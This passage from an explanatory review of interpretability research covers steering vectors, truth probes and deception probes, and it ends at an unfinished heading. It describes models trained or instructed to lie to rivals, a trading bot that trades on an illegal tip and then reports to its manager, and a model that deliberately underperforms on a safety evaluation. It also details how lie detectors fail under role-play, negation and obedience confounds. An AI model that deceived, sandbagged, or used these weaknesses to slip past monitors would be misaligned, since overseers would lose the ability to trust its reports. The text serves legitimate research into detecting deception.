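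Nguyen and colleagues found a more extreme case. Besides taking differences of means, they optimised vectors to make the model likely to produce reasoning that considered the hint. On MMLU, all the vectors of both kinds increased mentions of the hint by 24 to 28 points. They compared the directions on GPQA, where the two kinds of vector were almost orthogonal, with cosines between −0.04 and 0.04. But the vectors had hardly any effect on GPQA, and those for MMLU may have been more alike.

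The difference of means is not necessarily the most effective steering vector. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) computed a different single vector for one layer, which outperformed the difference of means in all 12 settings after tuning. On AxBench, a steering benchmark, its scores were 75 to 151 per cent higher. Effectiveness at steering therefore doesn't identify the model's own representation of a concept, because otherwise each better steering method would change which vector counted as that representation.

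### Is the vector the model's own representation?

Steering may also succeed for a reason other than the concept the vector is named after. Luo and colleagues used 64 facts from a science quiz to test vectors meant to favour truth over agreement with the user. The user gave a wrong answer in one version of each prompt and the right answer in the other. In all four combinations of two models and two scoring methods, steering moved the model towards the correct answer when the user was wrong. In three of the four, it moved the model away from the correct answer when the user was right. The vectors seem to have encouraged disagreement with the user, which looks like truthfulness if the user is always wrong.

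The fourth combination, Qwen3-14B choosing between complete responses, passed both checks. But when the same model wrote its own answers to users who were wrong, human raters found that steering raised the share of correct facts by only 1.6 percentage points, which was within the noise. Steering can therefore change multiple-choice scores without a detectable change in the text a model writes.

Even a vector with the intended effect might move activations to values they never reach in normal use. The model could then respond to the vector even if it never uses that direction itself. The intervention that Emneby and colleagues used for birth years is a closer test of what the model normally uses, because it sets the component along the vector to a value from another real input. That value may still be unusual in combination with the other activations.

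Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, state that interpretable steering alone does not establish that a direction is a feature of the model. They looked for evidence in how the model responds to small pushes. Activations tend to resist these up to a threshold, beyond which the later layers change markedly. If the model treats two directions as special, a mixture of them should need a larger push to cross the threshold than either alone.

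They described this with an exponent p. For equally sensitive directions, a push with components x and y crosses the threshold when

|x|^p + |y|^p = a constant

When p = 2, the effect depends only on the total length of the push, however the two directions are mixed. When p is above 2, a mixture of the two directions needs a larger push than either direction alone to have the same effect.

Contrast vectors for concepts such as gender, wealth and language had an average p of 2.42 in Gemma 2 9B. To make control vectors with realistic covariance but no common concept, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim averaged 30 differences between activations for randomly paired texts. These control vectors had an average p of 2.05, close to the 2.03 for isotropic vectors. The result for contrast vectors held in five other models.

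The difference is consistent but modest. At p = 2.42, an equal mixture needs a push about 6 per cent larger than a single direction, compared with 1 per cent at p = 2.05. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also report from preliminary experiments that searching for directions with the highest p finds some that do not otherwise behave like features. A high p therefore supports the claim that a direction is special to the model, but it doesn't establish what the direction represents.

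## Do truth probes find a representation of truth?

A truth probe separates a model's activations for true statements from those for false ones. Truth suits probing better than most concepts because simple statements are easy to label. For example, "The city of Paris is in France" is true, and replacing "France" with another country makes it false.

A truth probe can perform well without having found a representation of truth. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) cites three conditions that Harding proposed for a representation. The activations must carry information about truth, the model must use that information, and it must be possible for the activations to misrepresent whether a statement is true. Under the third condition, the representation should match what the model treats as true rather than the facts, so if the model treats a common misconception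 as true, the representation should be wrong about it too.

### The case for a truth direction

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, gave strong early evidence for the first two conditions. They wrote simple statements about where cities are, what Spanish words mean and which numbers are larger, and ran them through LLaMA-2 models. In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, probes trained only on number comparisons correctly classified more than 95 per cent of the statements about Spanish words. The two sets share almost no vocabulary, so the probes can't have relied on particular words.

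To test whether the model uses a truth direction, Marks and Tegmark added the direction to the activations at the end of a false translation, followed the translation with "This statement is:", and measured how far the model moved from FALSE towards TRUE. They also subtracted the direction from the activations for true translations. In the table below, 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model labelled false statements as true as confidently as it labelled true ones, or the reverse. All the directions are differences of means.

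| Source of the direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City locations | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| City locations and their negations | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The direction in the last row is a strong baseline. It came from non-factual texts that ended in either the most likely next token or the hundredth most likely, so it represents plausibility and uses no truth labels. It still had 70 per cent of the full effect in one test. Truth and plausibility are hard to distinguish with Spanish translations, because truth and log probability have a correlation of 0.95 in those texts. For negated translations the correlation is −0.89, so repeating the intervention on those would have been more informative.

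The accuracy results separate truth from plausibility better. Probes trained on likely and unlikely text did worse than chance on statements where truth and probability were negatively correlated. A probe that classifies such statements correctly must therefore use more than plausibility.

### What negated statements changed

Levinstein and Herrmann tested truth probes on sentences with "not". They followed a method by Azaria and Mitchell, which trains small neural networks on a model's activations for true and false statements about several subjects, nearly all of them affirmative. The model was LLaMA 30B. These are the accuracies on scientific facts:

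| Test statements | Layer 52 | Layer 56 | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative, from a subject left out of training | 81.0% | 82.1% | 82.6% |
| Negated | 37.3% | 37.3% | 40.8% |
| Negated, after adding affirmative facts and negated statements about companies to the training set | 60.1% | 56.8% | 52.6% |

Accuracy below 50 per cent means that the probes tended to classify true negated statements as false. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the probes had learned something that merely correlates with truth among affirmative statements.

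In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) explained this failure with two directions. True statements differ from false ones in the same way along the general truth direction, whether or not they contain a negation. Along the polarity-sensitive direction, the difference reverses for statements that contain one. (Polarity is whether a statement is affirmative or negated.) The next table gives the coordinates of each kind of statement, with the general direction first, where a and b are the strengths of the two signals.

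| | Affirmed | Negated |
|---|---|---|
| True | Paris is in France: (a, b) | Paris is not in Australia: (a, −b) |
| False | Paris is in Australia: (−a, −b) | Paris is not in France: (−a, b) |

If only affirmative statements are used, subtracting the false mean from the true mean gives (2a, 2b), which mixes the two directions. The dot product of this vector with a negated statement is 2a² − 2b² if the statement is true and 2b² − 2a² if it is false. The probe therefore ranks true negated statements above false ones if a is larger than b, ranks them below if b is larger, and cannot tell them apart if a and b are equal.

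If negated statements make up a share q of the examples, and half of them are true, the difference of means becomes (2a, 2(1 − 2q)b). At q = 1/2 the second coordinate is zero, which leaves only the general direction. Levinstein and Herrmann added 550 negated company statements, but these made up only about 3 per cent of their training set. In this simple model, 93 per cent of the polarity-sensitive signal would remain, which may be one reason the additional data helped so little.

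The polarity-sensitive direction might simply represent how closely Paris and France are associated. In the table, its coordinate is b for the two statements that pair Paris with its own country, "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", and −b for the other two. Marks and Tegmark suggested such an association as an explanation for the different geometry of negated statements. In their data, truth correlated with text probability at 0.85 for affirmative statements about cities and at −0.63 for negated ones, so the relationship between truth and plausibility similarly reverses with negation.

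Which signal is stronger depends on the layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on affirmative statements at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. From layer 4 to layer 10, these probes were nearly perfect on affirmative statements and had an AUC close to 0 on negated ones. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction explained about 38 per cent of the truth-related variance and the general direction about 10 per cent. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had analysed, each explained about 33 per cent. By the middle layers the general direction dominated, and the probes worked on negated statements as well. The formula 2a² − 2b² predicts this order. Poulis and colleagues infer that the two-dimensional picture describes a transition during processing. A researcher who probed only layer 7 could therefore have drawn the opposite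 conclusion from one who probed only a later layer of the same model.

Balancing negations removes one confound but may leave others. In an online discussion of *Truth is Universal*, a reader asked whether the general direction might be a mixture that would reverse for, say, statements in French. Bürger replied that the paper could not rule this out, but pointed to successful tests on new subjects, new kinds of statement and lies that a model generated in realistic scenarios. On those lies, a classifier built from the two directions was 95 per cent accurate, compared with 79 per cent for ordinary logistic regression.

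Levinstein and Herrmann list properties that a probe might detect instead of truth, such as "true and commonly believed" and "true and easily verified online". These confounds are hard to balance because researchers can label a statement confidently only if its truth is well established, and such statements are usually also widely believed and easy to check. The useful test cases are well-established truths that most people reject, and common misconceptions.

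### Searching for truth without labels

Contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Burns, Ye and colleagues introduced in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), does not use truth labels. For a question such as "Are cats mammals?", the researcher runs the model once with the answer "Yes" appended and once with "No". One answer is correct, but the researcher does not need to know which.

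Before training the probe, the researcher subtracts the mean activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, does the same for the "No" texts, and rescales both groups. This is meant to remove the contribution of the answer words themselves. The probe then gives the "Yes" text a number p⁺ between 0 and 1, and the "No" text a number p⁻. Training minimises the following loss, summed over all questions:

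[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term of the loss penalizes inconsistency, since the probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to 1. The second penalizes low confidence, which keeps the probe from outputting 0.5 for everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 are perfectly consistent but give a loss of 0.25.

Neither term depends on which answers are true. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that a probe for any yes-or-no feature of the questions can bring both terms to zero. Suppose half of the prompts end with the word "Banana" and half with "Shed". A probe that gives p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for every Banana prompt, and the reverse for every Shed prompt, has a loss of zero.

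The theorem shows that such a probe would be optimal, but not that training would find it or that a linear probe could express it. The word "Banana" appears in both members of a pair, so a linear probe cannot use that word alone to tell them apart. It can succeed only if the activations also encode the combination of the last word and the answer.

Farquhar and colleagues added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts about film reviews, using Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. Accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to 50 per cent. They trained CCS from 50 random starting points, and many of the resulting probes perfectly separated the prompts containing "Banana" from those containing "Shed". In a more realistic version, each prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes learned to predict her opinion instead of the sentiment of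 the review. With T5-FLAN-XXL, an instruction-tuned model, this happened only when the prompt repeated Alice's opinion several times.

A researcher who knew about the two words in advance could normalise the Banana prompts and the Shed prompts separately, which would remove the combination that the probe relies on. According to *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), CCS assumes that knowledge is the most prominent feature left once the difference between the two answer templates is removed.

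Normalisation is meant to keep the probe from learning to detect negation, but sometimes it fails. Levinstein and Herrmann trained CCS on plain statements paired with their negations, and its accuracy was between 50 and 57 per cent. At the last layer, its average output was 0.968 for affirmative statements and 0.035 for negated ones, so it had mostly learned to detect negation. These figures come from a probe with a hidden layer, which can use differences in spread that remain after normalisation subtracts the means.

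### How much do the pairs contribute?

The consistency and confidence terms in CCS may matter less than the answer pairs. A simpler method subtracts the "No" activation from the "Yes" activation for each question, then takes the direction along which these differences vary most (their first principal component). Farquhar and colleagues cite a comparison in which this method was about 97 to 98 per cent as effective as CCS in the original experiments.

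The algebra explains why the two methods agree. Let X and Y be the projections of a question's "Yes" and "No" activations onto a direction. Normalisation gives both an average of zero, so

Var(X − Y) = E[X²] + E[Y²] − 2E[XY]

The first two terms are large when the projections are far from zero, which corresponds to confidence. The last term adds to the variance when X and Y have opposite signs, which corresponds to consistency. Any direction that varies strongly between the two answers scores well under both methods, whether it represents truth or Alice's opinion.

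Even a random direction can do well. Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, warned that readers had become too excited about the CCS results after forming only a rough impression of them, and Farquhar and colleagues adopted Roger's comparison with randomly chosen probes. Random probes have an expected accuracy above 50 per cent for two reasons. First, CCS doesn't determine which end of its direction means "true", so researchers choose the end that gives the higher accuracy, and they do the same for random probes. Second, a random direction picks up some of any feature that dominates the differences within contrast pairs.

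A simple model shows how large this effect can be. Suppose truth accounts for r times as much variance in the pair differences as everything else together, and the rest is normally distributed over many directions. If the truth signal is also normally distributed across questions before taking its sign, a random direction's typical accuracy follows from its overlap with truth. For a truth signal of fixed size, averaging over random directions gives

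expected accuracy = 1/2 + arctan(√r) ÷ π

If truth accounts for half of the variance (r = 1), the average random probe is 75 per cent accurate. If truth accounts for a tenth (r = 1/9), the average is about 60 per cent. A CCS accuracy of 80 per cent would be impressive only in the second case.

Schouten and Bloem (2025) reformulate CCS as an eigenvalue problem, which has an exact solution and performs about as well. Because an exact solution doesn't depend on a random starting point, repeated runs would no longer differ in whether they find the word "Banana" or the sentiment of the reviews. However, the most consistent direction still might not represent truth.

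### When the true answer is also the prescribed one

A similar ambiguity affects supervised probes trained only on honest answers. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) studied this ambiguity with a game. The system prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1. A user then asks for it, claiming to be an ally or a rival. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It answers with one of two letters, and the letter that stands for each bit changes from trial to trial.

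With an ally, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always equal, so training a probe on ally trials to predict either one produces the same probe. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. With a rival, the two labels are always opposite, so the probe's AUC for the truth and its AUC for the prescribed answer must add up to 1. A truth AUC of 0.006 is the same result as a prescribed-answer AUC of 0.994.

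Jayabahu compared probes trained on ally trials with probes trained on both ally and rival trials, testing them on new rival trials at each model's final layer. Some models had learned the game through rewards, while others were only instructed to deceive rivals.

| Model | Rivals given a false answer | AUC, trained on allies only | AUC, trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, rewarded (average of three runs) | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
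| Llama 3.1 8B, rewarded | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, rewarded, but gave every rival the same bit | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, instructed | 93.7% | 0.019 | 1.000 |

The geometry is the same as for negation, with rival trials in place of negated statements and the prescribed answer in place of the polarity-sensitive signal. A probe trained only on ally trials learns a mixture of truth and the prescribed answer, and it reverses on rival trials if the prescribed answer is the stronger component. The last column shows that the true bit could still be decoded, although someone who saw only the AUC of 0.006 might conclude that training had taught Gemma to hide or discard the truth.

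The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separating the labels, because the probes trained on both kinds of trial also had about twice as many examples. The comparison also requires labelled examples of deception, which nobody has for a model that hasn't yet been caught deceiving.

A more serious limitation is that the prompt states the secret bit, so the probe may only be detecting a copy of it. Jayabahu therefore made a version in which the model had to infer the bit by comparing two numbers. In an instructed Gemma model, the probe trained on both kinds of trial stayed at chance up to layer 16 and later reached 1.000, whereas a stated bit was readable by layer 4. The delay is evidence that the probe detected something the model had computed. But this model deceived rivals less reliably, and three attempts to train the full behaviour by reward failed.

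Retraining a probe for every condition can be similarly misleading. Jayabahu gave Llama 3.1 8B 15 different system prompts for the game without changing its weights, trained a probe on ally trials under one of them, and applied it unchanged to the other 14. Its AUC on rival trials ranged from 0.875 to 1.000, while the AUCs of probes retrained for each prompt ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. For one prompt, the original and retrained probes were both perfect on held-out ally trials, but on the same rival trials the original scored 0.986 and the retrained probe scored 0.080. Validation on honest answers therefore can't show which probe will keep tracking the truth.

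However, a frozen direction can do worse than a new probe. When Jayabahu applied directions for a stated bit to the inferred-bit task, the AUC fell as low as 0.282 for the reward-trained Gemma model, while new probes reached 1.000. The model apparently did not represent "the true bit" along the same direction in both tasks.

The results also don't meet Harding's second condition. In the reward-trained Gemma model that always deceived rivals, adding the direction learned from both kinds of trial made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful.

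The layer also matters. The ally-only probes reversed at the final layer but decoded the true bit perfectly in earlier layers. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, similarly found that middle-layer probes trained in truthful contexts transferred well to contexts where the model had learned to give other answers. Activations near the output have to encode the answer the model is about to give, so a probe there is more likely to pick up that answer.

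### Statements that are neither true nor false

Most truth probes have only two labels, so they label every statement true or false. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) add a third label, "neither", for statements that the model's knowledge doesn't settle, such as a claim that an invented town is in an invented country. They define a statement as true for a model if the model's knowledge gives it a high enough probability, and as neither if the statement and its negation both fall short of their thresholds.

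The direction depends on whether the contrast set includes unsettled statements. Suppose one coordinate is 1 for true statements, −1 for false ones and 0 for unsettled ones. A second coordinate records whether the model recognises the subject, and is 1 for true and false statements but −1 for unsettled ones. True statements are then at (1, 1), false ones at (−1, 1) and unsettled ones at (0, −1).

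Subtracting the mean of the false statements from the mean of the true ones gives (2, 0), which puts unsettled statements midway between true and false ones. If the contrast set is half false and half unsettled, its mean is (−0.5, 0), and the direction becomes (1.5, 1). True statements now score 2.5, false ones −0.5 and unsettled ones −1. Unsettled statements score as less true than false ones because the probe partly measures recognition.

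A direction for falsehood computed in the same way is (−1.5, 1). It is not the opposite of (1.5, 1), because the angle between them is about 113 degrees rather than 180. With three groups, a single direction cannot represent both how true differs from the rest and how false differs from the rest.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad report that common linear classifiers don't capture reliable directions for truth, and propose a linear probe with three classes. The probe learns from all of a statement's tokens, so the researcher doesn't have to guess which token encodes whether the statement is true. Unsettled statements, such as claims about an invented town, are a useful control for any truth probe, since a high score on such a claim can't come from knowledge of the town.

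### One direction or several?

The best recent evidence for a general truth direction comes from *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026). They tested Llama 3.3 70B on five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, facts within fiction, and whether a described action was ethical. Probes trained on any one kind transferred well to the others. Plausible wording is very unlikely to explain why a probe trained on statements like "A triangle has three sides" also works on statements about whether someone behaved ethically, but the probes might be detecting general approval or acceptability.

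The same probes were close to chance (an AUC of about 0.55) on two other sets. In one, the model had changed its answer to match a user's opinion. In the other, a prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, and Ying and colleagues counted its true statements as lies because they went against the instruction. Under those labels, a probe that tracked only factual truth should have had an AUC near 0, and one that tracked only the expected answer should have had an AUC near 1. The intermediate result suggests that the probes tracked a mixture of the two.

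A probe trained on all the sets together did well on every one, which Ying and colleagues take as confirmation that general directions exist. One direction does separate all the examples, but this doesn't show that the model represents the different kinds of truth in a shared way. Suppose a model encodes truth about cities as (±1, 0) and truth about arithmetic as (0, ±1). A probe trained on one kind would be at chance on the other, but the direction (1, 1) would classify both perfectly. The joint direction also cannot represent factual truth alone, because the labels for the dishonest speaker reverse factual truth.

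A better test is whether a probe works on kinds of statements that were not in its training set. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, found that probes trained on one task failed on others, but that training on more than 40 varied datasets improved transfer. We would expect this if the datasets share a truth signal and each has different confounds. But Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, found good transfer between short conversations that end in a lie and poor transfer to longer ones.

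A probe's performance also depends on the kind of work needed to check a statement. Poulis and colleagues used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France", followed by a list. A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUC of 0.57 on lists of five, while a probe trained on five-city lists reached 0.82. The activations for the longer lists therefore contained information about the correct count, but in a different direction from the one the first probe had learned. The probes' failures on long arithmetic expressions are harder to interpret, because Poulis and colleagues did not check whether the models could solve them, and a model that hasn't worked out the answer can't represent whether the statement is true.

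Asking the model to judge a statement also changes the truth direction. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before simple factual statements, the truth directions were almost perpendicular to those found without the question. With the question, probes trained on two-step arithmetic transferred to facts with an average AUC of 0.96, much better than without it. Models may compute a verdict that is represented similarly across different kinds of statements when a task requires one, even if they encode truth in more varied ways when only reading.

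Low cosine similarity does not by itself show that two probes measure different things, because much of each direction may lie where activations hardly vary. Ying and colleagues therefore weight the cosine by the covariance Σ of the test activations:

w_A·Σw_B ÷ √((w_A·Σw_A)(w_B·Σw_B))

Across pairs of datasets, this measure explained 98 per cent of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56 per cent for the ordinary cosine. The close fit is partly expected, because the formula equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If one probe is almost perfect on that data, another whose scores correlate strongly with it must also do well. The measure is still better than the ordinary cosine for comparing truth probes from different contrast sets.

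Several related directions fit this evidence better than one universal direction. A probe that tracked only plausibility would not correctly classify both affirmed and negated statements, and one that tracked only the prescribed answer would not recover the true bit from models that were lying about it. But we would not expect a single direction to work for a bit stated in the prompt and reverse for one the model has to infer. Ying and colleagues also found five mutually perpendicular directions that each accurately classified all the kinds of truth they studied, so a probe that generalises well has not identified the only direction that does.

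The general directions have also been less useful for steering. Ying and colleagues found that steering with directions specific to one kind of truth raised the model's confidence in correct answers relative to incorrect ones, while steering with the general direction slightly lowered performance. They suggest that the model may encode general truth without using it to produce truthful answers.

Such a direction could serve another purpose in a model. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained a one-layer transformer on text in which true statements tended to appear together, as did false ones. The network first memorised individual facts and later learned to separate true from false linearly, because this helped it predict what came next. A direction learned for this reason might represent how reliable the current text is,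 which usually coincides with truth in encyclopedias but not in a conspiracy theorist's speech. Role-play can test the difference, and von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, found that many of eight existing probes fail when a model answers as a character with false beliefs.

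## Do deception probes detect deception?

Deception probes are classifiers that researchers train to tell from a model's activations whether the model is deceiving someone. "Deception" can mean several different things, and what a probe detects depends on which of them researchers labeled as deception in its training examples.

Suppose an airline's chatbot wrongly tells a customer that a ticket is non-refundable. This may be a mistake. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) defines lying as making a false statement while believing it to be false, so the chatbot lied only if it believed the ticket was refundable. The chatbot may also have been following the airline's instructions to deny refunds, or trying to stop the customer from claiming one. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) is mainly about this last case, which it calls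 strategic deception, defined as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to bring about some outcome.

Intention and falsehood can also come apart. A chatbot can mislead a customer with a true statement, such as "Refunds can take months", and it can state a falsehood to a reader who knows that it is fiction. Each target therefore needs its own contrast set:

| Target | Contrast that would isolate it | Confounds in common contrasts |
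|---|---|---|
| False statement | True and false statements on the same topics, including some that the model gets wrong | Negation, plausibility, what the model takes to be true |
| Statement the model takes to be false | Statements that contradict the model's view and statements that match it, with equal shares of factual truths | Factual falsehood, unlikely wording, disobedience, role-play |
| Instruction to deceive | The same reply after an instruction to deceive and after an equally unusual instruction that has nothing to do with deception | Wording of the instruction, role-play, topic |
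| Intention to mislead | The same reply under the same instructions, where only the effect the model expects on the listener differs | Instructions, falsehood, role-play, trained reflexes |

Instructions are the easiest of these to produce because one sentence in the prompt yields a labelled example, so many deception probes start from them.

### Probes trained on instructions

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, trained several probes that much later work tests or builds on. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) describe the main one in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. To train it, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues instructed the model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person making statements about the world, and inserted the same factual statement as its reply in both cases. They then trained a logistic regression on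 the activations at each token, except the last five, to predict which instruction the model had been given. For a statement about the blue whale, for example, the training data might include activations from "The blue whale is the" but not from the word that makes the statement true or false.

This contrast controls for the topic and vocabulary of the reply, which are identical in both sets. But the training examples contain no lie and no one to mislead. The resulting direction can include anything the instruction changes, such as playing a dishonest character, predicting a false ending or having the word "deceptive" in the prompt.

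The same researchers trained two other probes. One used role-play scenarios in which a character had a reason either to tell the truth or to deceive. For the other, they used a single question, "Are you being deceptive?", and subtracted the activations for "No" from those for "Yes", or the reverse, whichever worked better.

The training examples were unfinished statements about whales, and the test settings were much richer. In one, the model acted as a trading bot, traded on an illegal tip and then reported to its manager. In another, it deliberately underperformed on a safety evaluation. According to Jayabahu, the instruction probe's AUC in such tests was between 0.96 and 0.999, which is impressive transfer from such simple training examples.

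The best-known detection rate is less secure. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported catching at least 96 per cent of deceptive replies with a threshold that should flag only 1 per cent of ordinary ones. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this only by copying an apparent error in the published code. The code set the threshold at the 99th percentile of pooled token scores, although the probe judges a reply by its average score. When they set the threshold from the replies' averages instead, detection in the role-play test fell from 96 to 73.2 per cent. The original threshold must have been too low, so the 96 per cent came with a false-alarm rate above 1 per cent. The error doesn't affect the AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold.

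Natarajan and colleagues found that the probe also wrongly flagged harmless text, including many replies that involved writing fiction. In one of their examples, the model played a Boeing spokesperson told to emphasise safety, even if that meant leaving things out. When the model truthfully admitted that Boeing had known about a software problem, the probe flagged the admission as deceptive. The researchers suggest that the probe may flag true statements as deceptive when the model's role calls for a lie.

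They also tested a probe of this kind for Gemma 2 9B on ten datasets. Its AUC averaged 0.689 but ranged from 0.984 on lies that the prompt explicitly requested to 0.374 on a dataset in which the prompt pressured the model to deny known facts.

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes with different instructions, statements, layers and token positions to find out which choice affected performance most. The choice of instructions explained 70.6 per cent of the variation in AUC, the layer 2.7 per cent and the set of statements 2.5 per cent. In a repeat with Llama 3.3 70B, the instructions explained 71.0 per cent.

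They conclude that such probes detect an intention to deceive rather than the content of a statement. The figures would be similar if the probes detected the wording of the instruction, because wording and intention change together in these data. The percentages also depend on how widely the researchers varied each factor. A better control would use the same words without asking for deception, for instance by telling the model to translate the sentence "Pretend you are a deceptive person".

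As a remedy, the researchers wrote separate instructions for 16 types of deception, such as bluffing, evasion and concealment. Choosing the best of the resulting probes for each dataset raised the average AUC to 0.797, compared with 0.721 for the single probe that did best on a validation set. Part of that gain comes from choosing each probe on the test data. But when the researchers split each dataset in half, the best probe on one half was also the best on the other 45 per cent of the time, compared with about 6 per cent expected by chance. They also generated a test set for each type of deception, and the matching probe ranked among the top three in 8 of 16 cases, compared with 3 expected by chance. The probes therefore seem partly specific to their type of deception, but they also have a good deal in common.

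### Characters with false beliefs

A model playing a character can state falsehoods without being told to lie. Von Klinski and colleagues used short system prompts, such as "You are a staunch flat-earther," to give three models 15 characters, including a medieval physician and a citizen of the *Star Trek* universe. Each character was asked about 100 questions on which its beliefs conflict with the facts. The models also answered the same questions as the ordinary assistant, which gave 8,916 answers to the 1,486 questions that remained after human review.

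The researchers count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the ordinary assistant consistently says. By that definition, a model playing a flat-earther lies whenever it stays in character, even if the user asked for the role and nobody is misled. They chose this definition because false content can do harm whatever the model's reason for producing it. The test therefore measures whether a probe detects statements that contradict the assistant's usual view, and a probe could fail it while still detecting an intention to deceive.

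In the basic version, the system prompt reveals the label because every false answer follows a character prompt and every true one follows the assistant prompt. The researchers therefore made a second version in which both answers follow the character prompt. A probe must now classify "the Moon landing was real" as true even after a prompt that asks the model to play a conspiracy theorist.

They also built tests for particular confounds. In the format test, the prompt might require a number in square brackets and then ask for 7 + 6. The correct answer, "(13)", breaks the format, while the wrong answer, "[11]", follows it. A probe that measures obedience instead of honesty will give the wrong answer a higher honesty score and have an AUC below 0.5.

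The study covers eight earlier probes, one of them in two versions. These are the AUCs for Llama 3.3 70B:

| Training examples | Separate prompts | Same character prompt | Format test |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, plain text | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.070 |
| The same statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| True statements after "honest" or "untruthful" instructions | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.069 |
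| True statements after "honest" or "dishonest" instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a reason to be honest or to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Honest and deceptive answers, followed by "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Replies that repeat or contradict facts in the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| "Are you a helpful AI?", answered yes and no | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.046 |
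| "Are you being deceptive?", answered yes and no | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.956 |
| The researchers' own probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

Most of the earlier probes did well when the system prompt revealed the label. When both answers followed the same character prompt, the main probe of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues and the "Did you lie?" probe fell below chance. When both followed the assistant prompt instead, the "Did you lie?" probe had an AUC of 0.991, so the unfamiliar combination of prompt and answer doesn't explain the drop.

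The format test suggests a better explanation, since all but one of the earlier probes ranked obedient wrong answers as more honest than disobedient right ones. The exception doesn't look reliable either, because it scored exactly 0 in another test, where the prompt described a character who privately held a false belief but didn't have to voice it.

### How much of this is the training data?

Von Klinski and colleagues treat the study mainly as a comparison of training data because all the probes are linear. This is broadly reasonable, but the probes also differ in layer, token and fitting method. The two probes trained on true statements after contrasting instructions had nearly identical training data, yet their AUCs with the shared character prompt were 0.824 and 0.438. On Gemma 3 27B, the order reversed, with AUCs of 0.201 and 0.613.

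The choice of token can matter even more. With the same plain statements as training data, the probe's AUC rose from 0.607 to 0.898 when activations were read at a marker that ends the model's turn instead of at the last word. But its score in the format test rose only from 0.070 to 0.164, so most of the confusion with obedience remained.

To fix this, the researchers added training questions whose system prompt demanded the wrong answer. For example, the prompt might say to answer "No" to every question, before asking whether oxygen has the symbol O. They labelled "Yes" honest and "No" deceptive. In these examples, the honest answer goes against the prompt and is also the less likely answer, which reverses the usual pattern. The models assigned the obedient wrong answer more than 99 per cent of the probability shared by the two options.

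This approach is similar to adding negated statements to a truth probe's training data. The new questions made up a third of the training set, so by the same arithmetic as for negation, a difference of means would still keep a third of the obedience signal. The researchers instead used logistic regression, which can give obedience zero weight if truth alone separates every example.

The new questions raised the AUC with the shared character prompt from 0.885 to 0.976, and the score in the format test from 0.105 to 1.000. The improvement in the format test is unsurprising, because the new questions, like the test, put truth in conflict with obedience. The improvement with the character prompt is better evidence, because the training data contained no characters. On two Gemma models, the probe's average AUC over the characters was at least 0.900, although on one of the models it was only 0.693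 for a British wizard from the *Harry Potter* books.

A probe can pass tests for known confounds and still fail another test. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.990 on all three confound tests but 0.171 with the shared character prompt. For the new probe, the researchers kept only questions that the ordinary assistant answered correctly, so every statement that contradicted the assistant's view was also factually false. It is therefore unclear whether the new probe detects statements that contradict the assistant's view or statements that are false.

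### Would a more flexible probe help?

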